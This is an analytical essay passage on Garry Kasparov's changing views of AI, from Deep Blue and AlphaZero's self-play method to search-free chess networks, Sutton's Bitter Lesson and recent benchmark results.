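Kasparov has since moved closer to what Moravec originally wrote. In a Washington Post interview excerpted in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), he contrasted computation and chess with things a toddler does effortlessly, "like walking, recognizing a face or picking up an object", which he said had turned out to be extraordinarily difficult to automate. The interviewer asked whether recent progress had changed his view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. In the version published by Skai.gr as *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν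 οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), he replied that the past six months had increasingly confirmed that view.

Machines could beat the world chess champion long before they could walk reliably through a house, so his statement is historically correct. But it is partly out of date as a description of what machines cannot do now.

Faces are his weakest example. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that the best face-recognition program they tested performed about as well as the best forensic face examiners. Walking is no longer a good example either. In April 2025 a humanoid robot completed a half-marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes, although it needed fresh batteries and human helpers on the way.

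Kasparov himself gave another counterexample a few months after the interview. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI* (Kasparov, 2026), he wrote that millions of people have ridden in self-driving cars and that these are much safer than cars with human drivers. Driving depends on perception and the control of movement, the abilities that Moravec thought would be hardest for machines. However, it is a narrower task than what a toddler does in a day, because roads have markings and rules and a car does not have to handle objects.

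Picking up objects is the best of his three examples, at least in an ordinary home. The New York Times asked how anyone could write code that would get a robot around "each weird and particular home" to collect the laundry, sort it and clean the lint trap. This repeats Hassabis's point about rules, and roboticists have responded as he would expect, by training neural networks on large amounts of data. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented a model called π0.5 that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered in training and that no programmer had described to it, though it did not always succeed.

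Roboticists disagree about how far this method will go without more traditional engineering, a culture clash that Ken Goldberg discusses in AIhub's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026). In a 2025 article for Science Robotics, Goldberg pointed out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. There is no comparable record of hands picking things up, since people have recorded almost none of their movements compared with their reasoning. Even a machine that can learn without rules therefore has far fewer examples of a toddler's skills to learn from.

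## Deep Blue as an end, learning machines as a beginning

Chess programs do not have the robots' shortage of examples, because they can produce as many games as needed by playing themselves. Yet in 2010 Kasparov complained that every new program still searched through millions of possibilities using concepts from the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the pioneers had wanted a program that thought like a person, "perhaps even by learning the game as a human does", and he believed this would have been far more fruitful. Deep Blue's victory had not helped, because IBM soon shut the project down and other chess computing projects lost their sponsors.

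By 2017 Kasparov had found the kind of research he wanted in the game of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. Kasparov called Deep Blue the end and AlphaGo the beginning. He explained to O'Neill that the world chess champion had proved beatable "while barely scratching the surface of artificial intelligence". He said Deep Blue's algorithms were good for playing chess, but AlphaGo's machine-learning methods were "applicable to practically anything".

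### Learning programs before AlphaGo

Kasparov's teacher, Mikhail Botvinnik, was an electrical engineer and the world champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963. He spent decades on Pioneer, a program that took an alternative approach to brute force. In the Talks at Google conversation, Kasparov described Pioneer as an attempt at learning that failed because brute force "kept coming" like an avalanche.

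But Botvinnik built Pioneer by trying to write down how a master plans, so it was not a learning system in the usual sense. The program picked a target, traced the routes by which pieces could reach it, and considered only moves that helped or hindered the attack. In the late 1970s it solved a difficult endgame puzzle after examining a few hundred positions at most, but it never played a complete game. Its failure is evidence against copying a master's thinking by hand, but it provides little evidence about whether a program can learn.

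*Deep Thinking* describes an experiment from the early 1980s in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie and his colleagues gave a program hundreds of thousands of positions from grandmasters' games and let it work out what led to victory. When it played, it soon gave away its queen for almost nothing. Grandmasters rarely sacrifice a queen unless the sacrifice wins, so in the program's examples losing the queen was associated with winning.

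In his Fortune article, Kasparov blamed such failures on too little data and too little speed. But more grandmaster games would not have fixed this fault. Grandmasters almost never play bad sacrifices, so the program needed to try some itself and lose.

IBM had a strong self-taught program five years before Deep Blue's rematch with Kasparov. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, who worked at the company, presented TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing itself and came close to the best human players. Chess was harder to learn this way because a single overlooked capture can overturn a sound general judgement.

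In 2017 Kasparov told Hassabis that the return to learning might "prove to be superior". In *Deep Thinking* he had wondered how long AlphaGo would need to crush the best engines if it were applied to chess. That December, ChessBase (2017) gave the answer as "Four hours apparently".

### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

The program that took four hours was AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. It started with only the rules, whereas AlphaGo had first studied human games. David Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018).

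At its centre is a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a score between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The other is a list of the legal moves with a probability for each, which serves as a suggestion of where to look. At the start both are random. AlphaZero then repeats four steps:

1. It searches from the current position, using the network's suggestions to decide which lines to follow and the network's scores to judge them.
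2. It plays a move, usually one that the search examined often, and continues against itself until the game ends.
3. It adjusts the network so that its scores come closer to the actual result, and its suggestions come closer to the moves that the search preferred.
4. It plays more games with the improved network.

The search normally finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network to guess what the search found gives the next search a better starting point, and the two improve together. Unlike Michie's program, AlphaZero also learns from the many games it loses through bad queen sacrifices early in training.

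The search does not use minimax. It keeps an average score for each move and adds a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has seldom tried. Leaving out a scaling factor, the bonus is the network's probability, times the square root of the total number of tries, divided by one more than the number of tries for that move. Suppose the search has made 100 tries among three moves:

| Move | Network's probability | Tries | Average score | Bonus | Total |
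|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | +0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 16 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Move A has the best average, but the program looks at move C next because it has hardly examined C. If C turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A. AlphaZero therefore examines some moves far more than others, which is similar to the selective "type B" search that Shannon preferred in 1950. Silver and colleagues say this is arguably a more humanlike approach and credit Shannon with the idea.

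DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games during those "four hours", so one chip would have needed more than two years. The full training run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games.

### The matches against Stockfish

In his 2018 Science editorial, Kasparov reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading hand-built engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. His figures come from a preliminary version of the AlphaZero paper that DeepMind had released a year earlier. The final paper, by Silver and colleagues, appeared in the same issue as his editorial and gives different figures because it describes a later, larger match.

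| | Preliminary paper, 2017 | Science paper, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a side, plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, had objected to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, so it couldn't spend extra time on critical positions, and it had little memory for storing its analysis. Under fairer conditions AlphaZero's lead shrank by about half, but it was still clearly stronger. It won while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

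Kasparov attributed AlphaZero's victory to "superior understanding" and called it a case of "work smarter, not harder". He was pleased that the program played in an open, aggressive style like his own and valued active pieces above material. He argued that other programs reflect their programmers' prejudices, but AlphaZero programs itself, so its style "reflects the truth".

### Does AlphaZero understand chess?

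Kasparov mainly uses "understanding" to mean judgement without calculation. AlphaZero's match results cannot show how much of this it has, because even at 60,000 positions a second it searches nearly 11 million in three minutes.

A better test removes the search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the available moves. The network scores each legal move once and plays the best, without looking further ahead. In fast online games against people it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at about 2300.

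Judgement without search can therefore be very strong. But the network learned from scores that Stockfish produced by searching, so its judgement is partly a compressed record of calculation. The same may be true of a grandmaster who has spent years analysing games.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) complicated the distinction further by showing that a network's quick judgement can include some looking ahead. They studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with the search switched off. In a set of tactical positions, they used the network's internal activity to predict, with 92% accuracy, the move it would play after the opponent's reply.

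Kasparov also predicted in his editorial that people could learn from AlphaZero's knowledge. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper for the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess ideas, and kept those that another network could learn and that were uncommon in human play. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles of the same kinds, on which all four improved. The result supports Kasparov's prediction, although four people are a small sample and some of the gain may have come from practice.

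The evidence from AlphaZero gives less support to Kasparov's prediction, in *Intelligent Machines Will Teach Us, Not Replace Us* (Kasparov, 2018), that machines would "go beyond 'what' and tell us 'why'". The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves but had to work out the reasons themselves.

Kasparov was later less generous about AlphaZero. "It's not creative, it just sees the pattern, the odds," he said in Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020). He was denying that it was creative, not that it understood chess. His reason is strange because three years earlier he had told DeepMind's staff that recognising patterns and combining them into a big picture is "what humans are unique at". He had also told Mols that machines can be creative because only the result matters.

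Kasparov also thought AlphaZero overrated bishops compared with knights because bishops had done better in most of its games, and that an opponent could steer it into positions where that preference was a mistake. He had already warned in his editorial that learning systems would miss exceptions to their own rules.

The best evidence for this warning comes from Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaZero's methods. It won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a kind of encirclement whose danger KataGo did not detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a similar program. A program can teach itself to play better than any person and still badly misjudge positions it rarely meets, so Kasparov went too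 far when he wrote that AlphaZero's style reflects the truth.

### Sutton's objection: both machines won by computation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the kind of trial-and-error learning that AlphaZero uses), drew a different lesson from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years the most effective methods in AI have been general ones that use growing computing power. He named two, search and learning. Deep Blue won by search, and the Go programs won by both. In both games, researchers who tried to build in human knowledge fell behind.

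Sutton recalled that after 1997 these researchers were "not good losers". They said that brute-force search was neither a general strategy nor how people played chess. Kasparov has made both complaints. Sutton does not consider Deep Blue a dead end, because its lesson held again when AlphaGo succeeded twenty years later.

The amount of arithmetic AlphaZero did supports Sutton. Judging from the size of its network, scoring a single position takes roughly three billion operations. At 60,000 positions a second, AlphaZero performed about 180 trillion operations a second, far more than Stockfish's ordinary processors could. It examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it evaluated each one more thoroughly and did more computation overall.

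Deep Blue is an awkward example for Sutton, though, because its evaluation function contained thousands of patterns that people had chosen. Developers of Stockfish, a later engine, added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in 2023, but Stockfish still uses the same basic search method as Deep Blue, alpha-beta, to search tens of millions of positions a second.

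Kasparov's stronger point is about generality, and Sutton would agree with much of it. Deep Blue's chess chips were useless for anything else, whereas AlphaZero's algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game and adapted AlphaZero to play it. But "practically anything" is too broad for learning by self-play, which needs a task that a computer can simulate accurately and score. Language models, for example, get their basic training from enormous amounts of human text instead. Kasparov allowed for this limit in his editorial, expecting AlphaZero's model to spread to fields in which "virtual knowledge can be generated".

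### What Kasparov means by brute force in 2026

In the 2026 Washington Post interview, Kasparov seemed to have come to agree with Sutton. Friedel quotes him: "Brute computing force is ruling the world of AI." If he meant the same thing by "brute force" as he had in 2010, that would imply AlphaGo did not begin anything new.

The sentences around the remark compare the Cray supercomputers of fifty years ago with today's much faster phones, which shows that Kasparov was using "brute force" in a different sense than in 2010. He had used it then for choosing a move by examining millions of continuations, but in 2026 he meant the amount of computing power behind AI, whatever the machines do with it. AlphaZero relies on much less brute force than Deep Blue in the 2010 sense and much more in the 2026 sense.

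He also drew a different conclusion from Sutton's. In the version that Skai.gr published, he said that AI's progress had rested mainly on the leap in computing power, but that this was not enough because nobody knows exactly what intelligence is, including the people who prophesy superintelligence. That is a good reason to distrust any confident forecast, including one that machines will fall short.

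In *The Computer Scientist* (2025), an episode of his Atlantic podcast Autocracy in America, Kasparov asked the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about brute force. Marcus said there were two kinds. Deep Blue looked ahead through a huge number of positions, while language models do not look ahead at all and rely on a huge amount of data. He said that a model could correctly state that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then make that move in a game. He concluded that such models have no internal picture of the board.

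This is true of some models, but a network trained on text can still form a picture of the board. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a small language model only on written records of chess games. It made legal moves more than 99% of the time, and Karvonen could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Marcus's example shows only that a general chatbot of 2025 had not learned chess reliably.

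Kasparov summed up their discussion by saying that AI had reached a plateau and that more data would not take it to the next level. His forecast of what AI could do was wrong within a year. Marcus's narrower claim, that more data alone would not be enough, may still be right, since developers have also changed how they train and use their models.

### The limits Kasparov set in 2020

In the Wired interview, Kasparov said he did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He also did not believe that machines could transfer knowledge "from one open-ended system to another". He said that people set goals and look for ways to achieve them, while a machine "can only do the second part".

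These limits rest on an idea he had explained to Business Insider in 2017. Once people set the rules and the final goal, a machine can reach a level where no human can compete. He calls such a task a closed system and expects machines to dominate every one.

Kasparov told Wired, "With computers, in most cases you have to start from scratch." He was right about the machines he knew. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go separately, with a new network for each game, and its skill at one did not transfer to the others.

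*ARC-AGI-3*, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, examines this directly. It consists of small video games that the player has never seen and that come without instructions. The player has to press buttons to learn what they do, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on doing so as efficiently as people do. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

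In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

So machines no longer have to start from scratch with each new game. This refutes what Kasparov said about games but only weakens his claim about open-ended systems, because each ARC game still has fixed rules and a goal, even though the player has to discover them. The gap between the two scores also shows how much a model's score can depend on the setup people build around it. Kasparov told Wired that people would be "shepherds" who nudge algorithms in the right direction, and the adapted setup is an example.

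Mathematics is a harder case for him. Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, compares the rise of chess engines with the present progress of AI, and cites OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

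A proof is a closed system in one respect, because a computer can check every step against fixed rules. Finding a proof is much more open, because a mathematician has no list of legal moves from which to choose a new concept to define or a branch of the subject that might help. If Kasparov counts mathematics as closed because a computer can check the answer, his prediction is safe, but closed systems then include some of the most creative work people do.

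People still chose the Navier–Stokes problem, and ARC's designers chose the goals that Astra had to discover, so neither case contradicts Kasparov's third limit. He told Wired that David Silver talks about machines setting subgoals, "but that's not the same". An agent sets a subgoal when it decides to prove a smaller result on the way to a larger one.

Some researchers do build programs that invent their own goals. In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues describe agents that choose what to practise next, often because it is new to them or because they are improving at it. Kasparov could reply that programmers gave these agents their preference for novelty, but evolution gave people their curiosity, and we still consider people's goals their own. Kasparov told Hassabis that he fell in love with chess at five or six, while watching his parents try to solve a chess problem. He did not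 choose to be a child who would find that interesting. To defend his third limit, he would have to explain why a drive from evolution counts as one's own but a drive from a programmer does not.

Even Kasparov's old adviser Friedel takes a different view of AGI, writing in his comments on the Washington Post interview that leading experts expect it within just a few years. Kasparov told his podcast audience in 2025 that AI "is still just a tool", but he had written in 2018, after seeing AlphaZero's games, that machines "can be the experts, not merely expert tools".
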